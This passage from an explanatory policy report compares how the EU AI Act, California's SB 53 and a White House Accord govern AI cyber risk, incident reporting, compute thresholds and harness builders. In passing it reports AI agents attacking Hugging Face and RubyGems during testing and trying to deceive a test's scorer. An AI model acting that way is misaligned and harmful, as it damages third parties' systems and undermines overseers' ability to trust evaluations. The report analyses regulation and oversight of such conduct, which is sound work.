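According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, a weakness of this system is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. The signatories therefore want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Information requests alone are not enough, because a developer may honestly report a test that missed something.

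### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from a model's development. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this year's incidents. The case for applying the Act would be weaker if the attack on Hugging Face had involved only OpenAI's unreleased research model, and not GPT-5.6 Sol as well.

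OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

In May, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had not filed a report about the attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent could break into a company, take very little and arguably cause none of these.

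### California's transparency law

The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law turns some voluntary promises into duties, although it does not set a safety standard or require anyone's approval for a release. A company may choose its own threshold for dangerous cyber capability, but if it ignores the threshold in its published framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per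 violation. The company can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. For cyber offence, the model must also carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The 2025 espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets and approved the main steps, would probably meet neither condition. The EU's Code covers cyber offence much more broadly because it includes models that help human attackers.

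California's law does more to address models that a developer uses internally. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. OpenAI's research model was in internal use when it attacked Hugging Face.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve injury, death or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack caused none of these. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried hard to deceive the test's scorer, so one could argue that the attack was reportable on this ground. *When Reporting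 an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the incident to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

### The White House Accord

Federal testing and reporting arrangements are mostly voluntary, although the June export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was binding. The White House completed a framework for reviewing frontier models in August but did not make it public. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

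President Trump and six companies signed the Accord on 29 September. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
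2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each will form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

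The auditors have no deadline, so a company could meet every December deadline before anyone outside it had checked a single control. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. The Accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

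The Accord addresses accidents during testing, which both laws handle awkwardly. But it covers only its signatories, which do not include Amazon, Moonshot or Z.ai. All three companies publish open-weight models.

### One model under three regimes

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose coding model and leaves out all security exercises. Like Opus 5, the model turns out to be good at finding flaws and fairly good at exploiting them. The company plans to sell it in both the EU and California. Its legal duties depend on how much computing power the training took:

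| Training operations | AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | systemic-risk duties only if its capabilities match the most advanced models' or the Commission designates it | no frontier-model duties |
| 5 × 10^25 | presumed to have systemic risk, so the company must test it and reduce the risks | no frontier-model duties |
| 5 × 10^26 | the same | published framework, release report and incident reports as well |

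The Accord would apply at any of these sizes if the company had signed it and the model counted as a frontier model. But the Accord is not legally binding, so breaking its commitments would not in itself be illegal.

Leaving cyber training out of a model does not exempt the company from legal duties anywhere. In the EU, computing power usually determines whether the duties apply, and the model's capabilities determine how much the company must do. In California, computing power and revenue determine which companies have duties, and the model's cyber skill matters mainly through the thresholds in the company's own framework.

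This is sensible for training, since the Opus models acquired cyber skill without security exercises. Computing power is a cruder test. It is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but better training methods let later models reach the same skill with less computing power. The EU can respond by designating a smaller model. California's threshold has no such exception, so the law would not cover a model just below it, even one as dangerous as a model above it.

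The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover only models that can do a wide range of tasks. A small model trained only to attack computers, and unable to do anything else, might fall outside them.

### Who answers for the harness?

All three regimes focus on the company that develops the model. Riegler and colleagues argue that this overlooks whoever builds the harness, because a harness can add much of a system's offensive capability, as their experiment with a very small model suggested. They think the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do, which is often the harness builder.

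They find this principle in existing EU law. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, makes a manufacturer responsible for the whole product, including third-party components.

But suppose a five-person security firm downloads an open-weight model and writes a harness that makes it much better at breaking into networks. The AI Act has no role that clearly fits the firm:

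- The firm did not develop the model. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation. Writing a harness takes none.
- If the firm uses the harness only for its own tests, it may never place a system on the market or put one into service, which is what triggers many of the Act's duties.
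- Article 25 presupposes a high-risk system that someone then modifies, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose model with downloadable weights counts as one.

Riegler and colleagues accept that a lawyer might still fit the firm into one of the existing roles, but say such coverage would be contested and incidental. They don't propose a new category of liability or say who should pay when a harness causes harm.

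The Code of Practice already expects developers to test their models with good harnesses. This testing would reveal much of what a model can do, but not everything, because somebody may build a better harness after release, when the developer of an open-weight model can no longer respond.

The burden on small builders is a more serious objection. A five-person firm could not build anything like AISI's cyber ranges to test every new version of its software. A law could exempt small or non-commercial builders, much as the Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that is not supplied commercially. But an exemption for free software could cover some of the harnesses that matter most, possibly including the hacking frameworks that the NCSC linked to this autumn's attacks.

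Enforcement is even harder because anyone with the skill can write and share a harness, and the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign would not have sent a regulator an assessment of theirs. Riegler and colleagues concede this and limit the duty to people who report capability figures or rely on them, such as evaluators, companies that build products around models, and buyers. Restricting access to models would still be necessary because attackers will not comply with the duty.

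That makes the proposal easier to defend, but much less of a control on cyber offence. A government deciding whether to restrict a model would benefit from knowing whether a test score came from the model or the harness, but that knowledge would do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded both. The paper acknowledges that publishing harnesses so that others can check the scores can also help attackers, because they can use the same software.
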